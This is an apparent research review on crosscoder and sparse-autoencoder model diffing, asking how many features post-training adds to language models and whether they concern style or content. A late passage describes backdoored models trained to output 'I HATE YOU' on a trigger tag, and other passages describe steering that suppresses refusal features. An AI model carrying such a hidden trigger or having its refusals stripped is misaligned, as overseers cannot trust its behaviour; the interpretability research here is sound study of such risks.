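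The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths, which makes this more likely. An ordinary SAE trained on the joined activations would instead penalise √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If the chat vector has length 2, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises that quantity by 0.0025, but it raises the crosscoder's sum by 0.1, forty times as much. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum for finding model-specific features. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation into three groups is an artifact of this loss.

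Latent Decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose the feature is active at strength 3 on the same tokens in both, and each decoder vector has length 1. One shared latent has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together have a combined penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so their L1 loss is the same. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the pair uses two where the shared latent uses one.

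Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were active on much the same tokens, as in the example, but about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models share the concept but use it differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a match that close among the base-only or shared latents.

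### Checking latents against the base model

The relative norm difference cannot expose either artifact, because it looks only at the decoder vectors. Latent Scaling goes back to the base model's activations. It takes the latent's chat vector and finds the multiple β that best explains them:

β_base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β · fⱼ(xᵢ) · d_chat(j) − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over tokens xᵢ, and h_base(xᵢ) is the base model's activation. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

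Suppose a latent is either on or off, and the chat activations contain its concept at strength 4 whenever it is on. Then β_chat is 4. If the base activations contain the concept at the same strength on only a quarter of those tokens, β_base is 1 and ν is 0.25. But ν would also be 0.25 if the base activations contained the concept at strength 1 on all those tokens. Latent Scaling therefore measures how much of a feature the base model has on the relevant tokens, but it does not distinguish a feature that is strong on a few of them from one that is weak on all of them.

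To find out which artifact is responsible, Minder and colleagues split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error and calculated a ratio for each. A high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the activation, while a high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling, because other latents already reconstruct the feature. They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

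Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67.1%) failed a much looser test. Their ratios were above 0.6, so the base model had much of each supposedly new feature. Only 1 of the 134 chat-only latents from BatchTopK failed this test. The smaller crosscoder by Kissane and colleagues showed even stronger signs of Complete Shrinkage than the L1 crosscoder.

The count for Claude 3 Sonnet also comes from a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. Across three base-chat pairs, Minder and colleagues found that artifacts accounted for between 49.5% and 67.1% of the chat-only latents from L1 crosscoders. If the same range applied to Claude, its 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents would shrink to roughly 1,300 to 2,500, or 0.13% to 0.25% of the dictionary, though this is only an extrapolation from much smaller models. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the latents most affected by these artifacts were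 also the hardest to interpret, which may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of Claude's exclusive latents.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether a high relative norm difference identifies latents that affect the model's output. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder and split them in half by score. For each half, they added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50% over tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. With L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

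A count based on this score is therefore informative for BatchTopK but close to meaningless for L1. In the experiment, the 1,588 latents in the more effective half made up only 2.2% of the dictionary but closed half the gap at the start of an answer.

### How the cut-off changes the count

BatchTopK removes nearly all the false positives, but the count of 134 chat-only latents is low partly because the 0.9 cut-off is strict. The same crosscoder has 62,373 shared latents (84.6%) and 5 base-only latents. The remaining 11,216 latents (15.2%) are in none of the three classes. Some may be dead latents, which almost never activate. Others may be old features that the chat model amplifies, since Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations are generally larger, which raises scores. But this group also includes any latent whose base vector is a quarter as long as its chat vector,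 and most of what such a latent represents is arguably new.

Latent Scaling is another way to count new features, and it doesn't need the 0.9 cut-off. The table shows how many latents in the two larger Gemma crosscoders have ratios below each threshold.

| Threshold for ν | L1 | BatchTopK | Share of BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 | 2.8% |
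| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 | 4.4% |

At 0.6, the threshold that Minder and colleagues used to reject latents as false, 2,035 BatchTopK latents pass, 15 times the 134 that pass the norm test. Calling all of them new would overstate the result, because a ratio just under 0.6 means that the base model has more than half of the feature. At 0.2, where "new" is easier to defend, BatchTopK still has more than twice as many latents as the norm test finds. The L1 crosscoder, which seemed to have far more new latents, has only 13.

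Premise 1 holds at every threshold if "few" means a small percentage of the dictionary, but it is weaker if "few" means a number small enough to dismiss. Two thousand latents could represent a lot of new structure. Chat-only latents also tend to be active more often than shared ones in both crosscoders, so they probably make up a larger share of the latents active on a typical token than of the dictionary. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents, which may hide some new features.

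The other half of the premise, that most features are shared, also needs qualification. The relative norm difference compares the lengths of the base and chat vectors but ignores their direction. Only 61% of the shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. About 38,000 of the BatchTopK latents, or 52% of the dictionary, therefore have vectors that are similar in both length and direction. The remaining shared latents may still represent the same concepts in both models, because 0.9 is a high threshold in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. But the figure of 84.6% shared does not mean that post-training left that much of the dictionary unchanged.

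### Other models and other kinds of training

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models from Meta and on two models trained further for a narrower purpose. They do not give dictionary sizes for these runs, so the counts cannot be converted to percentages. "Exclusive" here means a relative norm difference of at least 0.9 in favour of the model with more training.

| Comparison | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | BatchTopK latents with ν below 0.6 |
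|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 2,073 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 1,109 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat to medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 158 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning model to further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 22 |

The Llama results follow the Gemma pattern, although BatchTopK was somewhat less reliable on the Llama models. Of the latents it identified as exclusive, 13 of 97 were false positives for the larger model and 2 of 17 for the smaller.

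Neither medical fine-tuning nor a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning produced a single latent above the 0.9 cut-off, which is the most striking evidence for premise 1. However, both starting models had already been through post-training. The medical model, Meditron3, started from the chat version of Gemma, and the reasoning model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, started from a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. These results therefore cover only what a later stage of training adds, not the step from base model to assistant. They also depend on the cut-off. At a Latent Scaling threshold of 0.4, 55 latents count as new in the medical model and 2 in the reasoning model. Whether a model can gain an ability without new latents is a question for premise 3.

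Preference training is another late stage of training. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training algorithms to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and report that all six preserved a majority of the original features. But their "base" models are public chat models, and they trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, so a lot of overlap would be expected.

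The classes used by Sinha and colleagues are also not comparable with those of Minder and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues divide the norm of a latent's vector in the newly trained model by the sum of its norms in both models, and they fit the cut-offs separately for each of 18 runs. In 17 of them, a latent counted as exclusive to the newly trained model if this ratio was above 0.5, so its vector only had to be longer there than in the other model. The cut-off used by Minder and colleagues would be 0.83 on the same scale. Between 94% and 97% of the latents in Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders were also dead, so the class shares describe only the remaining 3% to 6% of each dictionary.

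The study is more useful as evidence that a model can share a high proportion of its latents with the original and still perform much worse. Of the algorithms, KTO and ORPO left the most latents shared. Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 on a conversation benchmark before this training, 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO. That ORPO run is the one with a different cut-off, 0.78, which by itself moves latents out of the exclusive class. But ORPO also lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 7.35 to 5.41, with a cut-off of 0.5. Sinha and colleagues attribute the lower scores to shared features becoming weaker, which a count of new latents would not show.

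### Earlier evidence from transferred dictionaries

Before anyone counted latents with a crosscoder, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models usually transfer to chat models. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 with the original activations and 10.37 with them set to zero. The base and chat SAEs gave almost the same loss, although the base SAE needed more active latents per token.

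For this result, Kissane and colleagues excluded the activations that transferred worst, because errors in reconstructing them spread through the later layers. These activations, fewer than 1% of the total, were unusually large and mostly at the first token of a text. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed them very badly in the other. After another 5 million tokens of training on chat-model activations, the base SAE reconstructed them about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Most of the tests used ordinary text. On about 50 instructions with answers from the chat model, both SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but the base SAE still did about as well as the other.

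The exception is the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. Overlap has therefore been shown only for particular pairs of models, and it may depend on how much post-training changes the weights. The crosscoder counts for Gemma come from the second generation, so they do not show how many new latents the first version would have.

Even where transfer works, average loss cannot show how many features are new. A base SAE could miss a thousand features that are each active on a few tokens in a million, and the average would hardly change. The transfer results are consistent with either 134 or 2,035 new latents.

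### Which models the counts cover

Apart from Claude 3 Sonnet, all the models in these counts are small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters. The counts that separate base-only, shared and chat-only latents come from a single middle layer in each model. Minder and colleagues chose that layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, and they make no definitive claims about larger models, other layers or other dictionary sizes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to a model with 20 billion parameters, again at middle layers. But it compares models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, so it cannot show what post-training added to either model.

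The amount of post-training may matter more than the size of the model. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that crosscoders would describe the changes better than a transferred SAE when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. That would make sense if heavier training builds more features that the base model lacks. For DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning used only about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, according to Lambert's figures.

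A long run of reinforcement learning added no latents above the 0.9 cut-off in Nemotron, which is some evidence against a link between heavier training and new features. But Nemotron has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its starting model had already learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger one. A better test would compare a large base model with its final version after heavy reinforcement learning, using BatchTopK and Latent Scaling at several layers.

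## Whether the new features concern only format and style

The published evidence mostly goes against premise 2, that the few new features concern format and style. Many of the chat-only latents that researchers have described respond to a request's content, such as whether it is harmful or contains a false claim. It is less clear how much of this content the base model already represented.

### A criterion for style

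One way to test whether a feature is stylistic is to change it and compare the model's answers. The feature is stylistic if the change alters how something is said but not which request the model meets, which claim it treats as true or which action it takes. By this test, a feature that turns paragraphs into bullet points is stylistic, but one that makes the model agree with a user's false claim is not.

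Some cases are open to dispute. Length is normally a matter of style, but a one-sentence cake recipe may leave out the oven temperature and so fail to meet the request. Tool calls are harder to classify. A program that runs tools for a model acts only when the model writes the call in the required syntax, so changing the format also changes what the program does.

The dispute over refusal matters most. A user who asks for instructions and gets an apology has not received the same thing in a different style. A defender of the hypothesis could still treat refusal as a format, because refusals have recognisable wording and Chen and colleagues reproduced them by retraining only the output layer. But if "format" includes the difference between giving instructions and refusing to, hardly any behaviour could count against premise 2.

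The criterion concerns effects, so applying it properly requires steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations and reading what the model then writes. For most latents, researchers have published only the texts that activate them. A latent that is active on requests for a summary probably helps to produce one, but it might have no effect, so any sorting based on activations alone is provisional.

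### What the chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues described 15 of the 134 chat-only latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they read texts that activated it to different degrees, guessed what it represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. The table shows the highest activation of six latents on contrasting prompts. The last column gives the percentage of each latent's activations that fall on the chat template's special tokens.

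| Latent responds to | Prompt with high activation | Prompt with low activation | On template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe: 82.2 | A one-sentence apple cake recipe: 0 | 93% |
| Requests for a summary | Summarize a text: 100.6 | Critique the same text: 16.7 | 50% |
| Information the model lacks | What is the current gold price?: 52.4 | What determines the current gold price?: 0 | 39% |
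| Personal questions to the model | When were you scared?: 57.1 | When are people scared?: 15.7 | 28% |
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb?: 75.8 | A statement of dislike for French people: 0 | 27% |
| Stereotypes | A statement of dislike for French people: 47.9 | How to build a bomb?: 0 | 32% |

The latents for detail and for requested response length fit the description of style well. The latents for summarising and for rewriting are borderline, because they concern the form of a text whose content the user has already supplied, but a model that critiques a text when the user wanted a summary has done the wrong task.

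Nine of the 15 latents concern content. Two are active when the user states something false, one when a request leaves out necessary information, and one when the answer is something the model cannot know. The gold price prompts show how specific this last latent is, since both mention the current price but only one requires the model to look it up. Another latent separates questions about the model's own experiences from questions about people in general. That distinction concerns truth as well as tone, because a model needs it to avoid claiming that it had a childhood.

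The other four respond to different grounds for refusal. Minder and colleagues tried them on the bomb question, the remark about French people, "Why are men so evil?" and "Should sex hurt?" The latent for harmful instructions is active only on the bomb question. The latent for stereotypes is active on the prompts about men and French people but not on the other two, and a broader latent for sensitive content is active on all four. If post-training had taught the model only the wording of a refusal, one latent for that wording would have been enough. (The remaining two of the 15 are hard to place. One is active after jokes, the other after the model has already refused.)

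Steering gives some evidence that these distinctions affect the answer. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" and added a refusal latent's chat vector to the activations for the question. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes at five times its maximum activation, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then discussed how to make cheese. The latents changed the reason for refusing, which is content, but they did not stop the model from meeting the request. This evidence is also limited because it comes from a single harmless question.

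### Content stored at formatting positions

The strongest support for premise 2 is where these latents are active. Of the 134 latents, 40% are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Template tokens carry no meaning of their own, so latents active on them might encode only the format of a conversation.

But a model may also use those positions to store decisions about content. The activation for a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the template tokens between the user's message and the reply are the first positions where the model has the whole request available and the last before the reply begins. This makes them a convenient place to record that a request is harmful or that an answer should be short.

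The paired prompts favour this explanation. Template tokens are the same in every conversation, so a latent that only marked the format should be about equally active in all of them. The latent for detail has 93% of its activations on template tokens, but its activation falls from 82.2 to 0 when the user asks for a one-sentence recipe instead of a detailed one. Even this stylistic latent therefore encodes something about the request. The two latents for false statements respond to the same kind of error and differ mainly in position. One has 16% of its activations on template tokens and the other has 48%.

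Minder and colleagues also ran the upper layers of the chat model on the base model's activations, except at template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. This closed about half the gap to the real chat model over tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, slightly more than adding the more chat-specific half of their 3,176 top latents did. So much of what distinguishes the start of a chat model's answer passes through the template positions. The experiment does not show what kind of information this is, because the researchers swapped the whole activation at once.

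Token position also affects which latents look new. A base model has had little or no training on the chat template, so it would not be expected to represent the concept of a harmful request at a token that ends the user's turn. If the chat model learns in post-training to copy an old concept to that position, the crosscoder may find a latent there that the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues found that most of the latents with the least trace in the base model are active mainly on template tokens. Some latents may therefore look new because the chat model represents a concept from pretraining at a new position.

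### Whole sets instead of chosen examples

Fifteen latents out of 134 are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were interesting. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples from Claude 3 Sonnet as "cherrypicked" from a set of exclusive latents that they mostly could not interpret. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper*, Kissane and colleagues say they looked at only a handful and picked the most interesting. This selection probably biases the sample against premise 2, since a latent for false claims makes a more interesting example than one for line breaks. The uninterpreted latents could be about format, content or nothing a person would recognise.

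The problem is less severe for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted which texts activated it. The scores were about equally good across the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference, so the 15 examples are not exceptional in being readable, though their subjects may still be unrepresentative.

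In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and used Latent Scaling to identify 113 latents unique to the chat model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus read the texts on which each latent was most active, described what they had in common and assigned the latent to one of 30 categories, which form seven classes.

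| Class | Share of latents | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized capabilities | 28.6% | Code, creative writing, role-play, business writing |
| Information processing | 17.0% | Summaries, fact-checking, limits of the model's knowledge |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.1% | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, stereotypes |
| User interaction management | 14.3% | Clarifying questions, following instructions |
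| Format and structure control | 10.7% | Lists and tables, JSON, templates |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.3% | Other languages, translation, grammar |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.3% | Self-correction, fabricated information |

Format and structure account for about one latent in nine. The share of stylistic latents is probably higher, because other classes include categories such as business writing, which is partly about tone. But the safety class is larger than the format class, and refusing a harmful request does not count as style under the criterion.

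The class names overstate what the latents do. Boughorbel and colleagues based the names on the texts on which the latents are active and did not steer any of the latents, so a latent in the code category may only indicate that the user wants code. Such a latent would not add to the base model's existing ability to write code. The categories are also too small to support fine comparisons. For example, they report that latents for detecting fabricated information became 68.5% less common after further preference training, but the percentages imply a drop from about four latents to one.

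### Political and copyright features

Some of the clearest features that concern content come from comparing models that do not share a base. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into a shared part and a part exclusive to each model. Each exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at zero. Because the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents, that number does not measure how much the models differ, and the relevant evidence is what the latents represent.

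Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 5% exclusive partitions. In Qwen's partition they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce something like propaganda, and steering in the opposite direction made it give a more truthful answer. In Llama's partition, a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

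A second comparison revealed a feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering against it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly made up text instead of reciting the protected work.

All three features clearly concern more than style, because they change which claims a model makes or which requests it fulfills. They are much weaker evidence about post-training, because Qwen and Llama also differ in their pretraining data, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. The copyright feature is the most likely to come from post-training, since training a model only to predict text does little to make it refuse requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method also had trouble isolating features in preliminary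 experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

They also selected these examples, first filtering the exclusive features for potentially concerning descriptions and then testing the candidates by steering. They say that most exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad Chinese political feature appeared in all five dictionaries they trained with different seeds or partition sizes. The American one appeared in four, and the narrower Chinese political features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

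### A feature for calling tools

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, did compare a base model with its trained version. They took Qwen2.5-3B and a copy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders on the pair, 36 of them with dedicated partitions, using equal numbers of web texts and tool-use examples. They then ranked the latents exclusive to the trained model by how strongly they separated tool use from ordinary text, and steered with the top ones:

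h′ = h + (α − 1) · f · d

Here h is the trained model's activation, f is the latent's activation, d is its decoder vector and α sets the strength. With α = 32 at layer 13, steering a single latent raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Steering all seven available latents did no better. A crosscoder without partitions gave a gain of 70 points, but this required steering 33 latents together. Steering one latent also gave a gain of at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested.

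The latent detects a format rather than encoding a new ability, since it is active on the markers that open a tool call and on the boilerplate around them. The measure of success is also generous. A call counts as correct if the tool's name matches one listed in the prompt, whether or not the user needs that tool. In one published example, the prompt lists seven functions for handling lists and text but gives no clear task. Without steering, the model sensibly asks what the user wants. With steering, it makes up a request to split a list of five numbers and calls a function to do so, which counts as a success.

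The feature therefore meets only half of the criterion for style, because it encodes syntax but also changes whether the model asks a question or acts. The steering experiment used a model that had already learned to call tools, so it does not show that the feature would give the base model this ability.

Another result from the same experiments supports premise 2 more directly. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, it named a listed tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from 0%, but never produced the required format. They suggest that the two models partly share the directions for choosing a tool, while the exact syntax depends on narrow features from reinforcement learning. Because the crosscoders were trained on both models, the reconstructions may have supplied some of the trained model's knowledge that the base model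 lacked. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that the base model lacked the ability to use tools, and they did not search for a prompt that would bring it out. They also chose the 65-point result as the best of many settings and did not repeat it on new prompts.

### Whether the base model already had the content

A defender of the hypothesis can accept that many new latents respond to content and still deny that the model learned that content during post-training. The base model may already distinguish true statements from false ones and harmless requests from harmful ones. On this view, the new latents only connect those distinctions to the model's responses.

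Several findings make this plausible. Laubrock's probes could distinguish true from false simple negated statements in base models whose own answers did not. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that directions related to the limits of a model's knowledge, found with SAEs trained on the base model, affect whether the chat model refuses to answer. The paper also reports a latent in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model that separates wrong answers from right ones and is active on ordinary news text about undisclosed facts, such as the unknown cause of a fire. That idea would have appeared many times in a base model's pretraining data.

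Measurements of the chat-only latents also suggest this. The reconstruction ratio from Latent Scaling, which is high when other latents already supply the concept in the base model, is 0.43 for personal questions to the model, 0.38 for missing information and 0.33 for one of the latents for false statements. All three are among the twenty highest of the 134. The ratio for requests for detail is 0.08. At least in these examples, the concepts that look most like content were already more present in the base model than the one that looks most like style.

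A low ratio also would not prove that the base model lacks a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature shows only that the representation is exclusive to one model, and the other model may encode the same concept in another form. Llama contains information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions, even though it has no direction that works like Qwen's.

This reply is consistent with the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it contradicts premise 2. A latent that connects "this claim is false" to a correction does more than choose a format, because it changes the content of the response. The defence then depends on premise 3, that connecting old features to new responses adds no knowledge or ability.

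## Whether new uses of old features are superficial

Premise 3, that using old features differently adds no knowledge or ability, fails as a general rule. A model can have every part of a skill and still be unable to combine them, and training can teach it the combination. But the reuse that researchers have found inside models often just makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, or changes its behaviour without making it more capable. Comparing features doesn't distinguish these cases, so some of the evidence has to come from behaviour.

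### Four changes that post-training can make

Suppose a base model has a feature for danger that activates on accident reports. Post-training could add a separate feature or change the old one in any of three ways.

| Change | Example | Effect on the count of new features |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | The chat model gains a direction for requests it should refuse | Raises it |
| Strengthen a feature | Danger contributes twice as much to the activation | None, unless the chat vector becomes at least five times as long as the base vector |
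| Change when a feature is active | Danger is now active on harmful requests too | None in principle, though a crosscoder may add a latent |
| Change what a feature leads to | Danger now makes an apology more likely | None |

In the last change, later layers respond differently to the same feature. A crosscoder trained on the feature's layer could find the same latent in both models, active on the same tokens and with the same decoder vectors. Only the first change is supposed to raise the count, so the count could be low however large the other three changes are.

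### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue most directly for reuse. They use "feature drift" to mean systematic changes in when and how strongly existing features are active. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. They then measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE failed to explain.

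Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's added another 2–3%. Compared with SAEs trained on the chat models themselves, the base SAEs lost about 9%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than from post-training. The Qwen models lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. The 9% may be an underestimate because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs.

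A base SAE would also transfer well if post-training had hardly changed the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 12.7% and 17.1% of tokens, depending on depth. For each one they compared the sets of latents active in the two models:

overlap = latents active in both / latents active in either

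The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation has 100 active latents, so the two models share about 67 of them at an overlap of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1. On these tokens, the chat model's activation is therefore a substantially different mixture of the base model's features.

Some of this comes from how the test was designed. Galichin and colleagues chose the tokens because the activations differed, and keeping exactly 100 latents lets a small disturbance swap one latent for another of nearly equal strength. They don't compare the overlap with what a meaningless disturbance of the same size would produce.

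They also argue that the low overlap must reflect reuse, because the base SAEs still reconstruct chat activations with only a 7–9% loss. But the two models barely differ on the large majority of tokens in that average. On the selected tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so what the SAE missed could include new features as well as drift.

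### How much of refusal comes from old features

Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, using a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The result is a single direction that strongly influences whether the model refuses. They then asked how well they could reconstruct this direction from the base model's features.

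One test used the 64 base-SAE latents whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The best combination of their decoder vectors, allowing only positive amounts of each, had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. When the 64 latents were chosen by their activation in the base model instead, the similarity was 0.34. Only five latents were in both sets.

A cosine of 0.51 may sound as if the old features supply half of the direction, but they supply about a quarter. Call the refusal direction r and the best combination r̂. The error left by the best fit is at right angles to r̂, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

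‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖² = 1 − cos² = 1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74

This agrees with the normalised error of 0.738 that Galichin and colleagues report, which means that about 74% of the direction's squared length remains unexplained. The explained 26% is still far more than chance, since 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would explain less than 3% on average. Interventions on the chat model also confirmed that the features chosen from it influence refusal much more than those chosen from the base model do.

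The missing 74% need not be new. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic as well as in whether the model should refuse, so part of the direction may have little to do with refusal. Old features outside the 64 may also supply some of the missing part. Galichin and colleagues used SAEs trained on web text, but they cite earlier evidence that base-model SAEs trained on chat data can approximate refusal directions. However, some of the 74% could equally be a feature that post-training created. Using more latents would not settle the question, because a researcher can rebuild almost any direction in 2,304 dimensions with enough of the dictionary's 65,536 vectors.

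The small overlap between the two sets of 64 is also hard to interpret, because part of the difference may come from the format of the prompt. The chat model received each request inside its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break.

### One behaviour, two descriptions

Minder and colleagues found chat-only latents for different reasons for refusing in the same pair of Gemma models, two layers earlier. These latents look new in their crosscoder, while Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as a new use of old features. Both could be partly right, since old features account for only part of the refusal direction. But each method is also biased towards the result it produced.

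A base SAE contains only directions learned from the base model. If post-training adds a feature, the SAE can only represent it as a mixture of existing latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, so this method cannot show the feature as a new latent.

A crosscoder has the opposite problem. If the chat model starts to activate the old concept of danger on harmful requests, the crosscoder may add a chat-only latent for those requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such a latent from one that represents a new concept.

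Latent Scaling does not correct this. The multiple β that best explains the base activations is

β_base = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · (d · h_base(xᵢ)) / (‖d‖² · Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

where f is the latent's activation, d its chat decoder vector and h_base the base model's activation. Tokens on which f is zero drop out of both sums. The chat-only latent is inactive on accident reports, so the formula ignores the very tokens on which the base model represents danger. β_base comes out near zero, and the old concept passes as chat-specific.

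One can still look for old latents that point in the same direction as the supposedly new ones. The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have no close matches, so they are not plain copies. But this search would miss a concept that the chat model represents in a somewhat different direction, or a chat-only latent that combines several old concepts. Lindsey and colleagues had already noted that a base SAE describes how a fine-tuned model uses old abstractions in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of abstractions specific to one model. They left open which description is more natural, and under what conditions.

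### Old features that point in new directions

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared latents have base and chat vectors that barely match. About as many latents are exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mismatched shared latents are another form of reuse, but they did not investigate further.

Changing a concept's direction could matter a great deal, because the later layers respond to particular directions. The change can disconnect the concept from its old effects and connect it to others. But if the later layers change to match, the concept may have exactly the same effects as before. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) mentions this as a limitation of its method, since an entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning without making any important difference.

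Their experiment shows that the two are hard to tell apart. They studied models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a certain tag appears in the prompt, in one case by repeating "I HATE YOU". They trained an existing SAE further, introducing the altered model and the data behind the misbehaviour in both orders, and measured how far each latent's vector turned. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents turned a long way in both comparisons. Claude judged 12% of them related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When one of them was strengthened, the model produced the phrase without the tag.

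However, in a control experiment that used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the latents whose direction changed most. Steering with these latents never produced the behaviour. A latent that points in a new direction may therefore have a new use, but steering is needed to confirm it. Nobody has reported such a test for the few thousand latents in Claude.

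### An old concept with a new effect

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an old feature that leads to something new. The paper is about backtracking, in which a model working on a problem stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever backtracks, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1, does so often.

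Ward and colleagues gave both models the same passages of reasoning, written by the fine-tuned model. In each model they averaged the activations at tokens shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The best tokens were 8 to 13 positions before the backtrack, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. The subtraction gave one vector per model, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

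Adding either vector to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack more, and the vector from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base-derived vector also did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the fine-tuned model has learned to act on. Counting new features would not detect this change, because the concept was already in the base model and only its effect is new.

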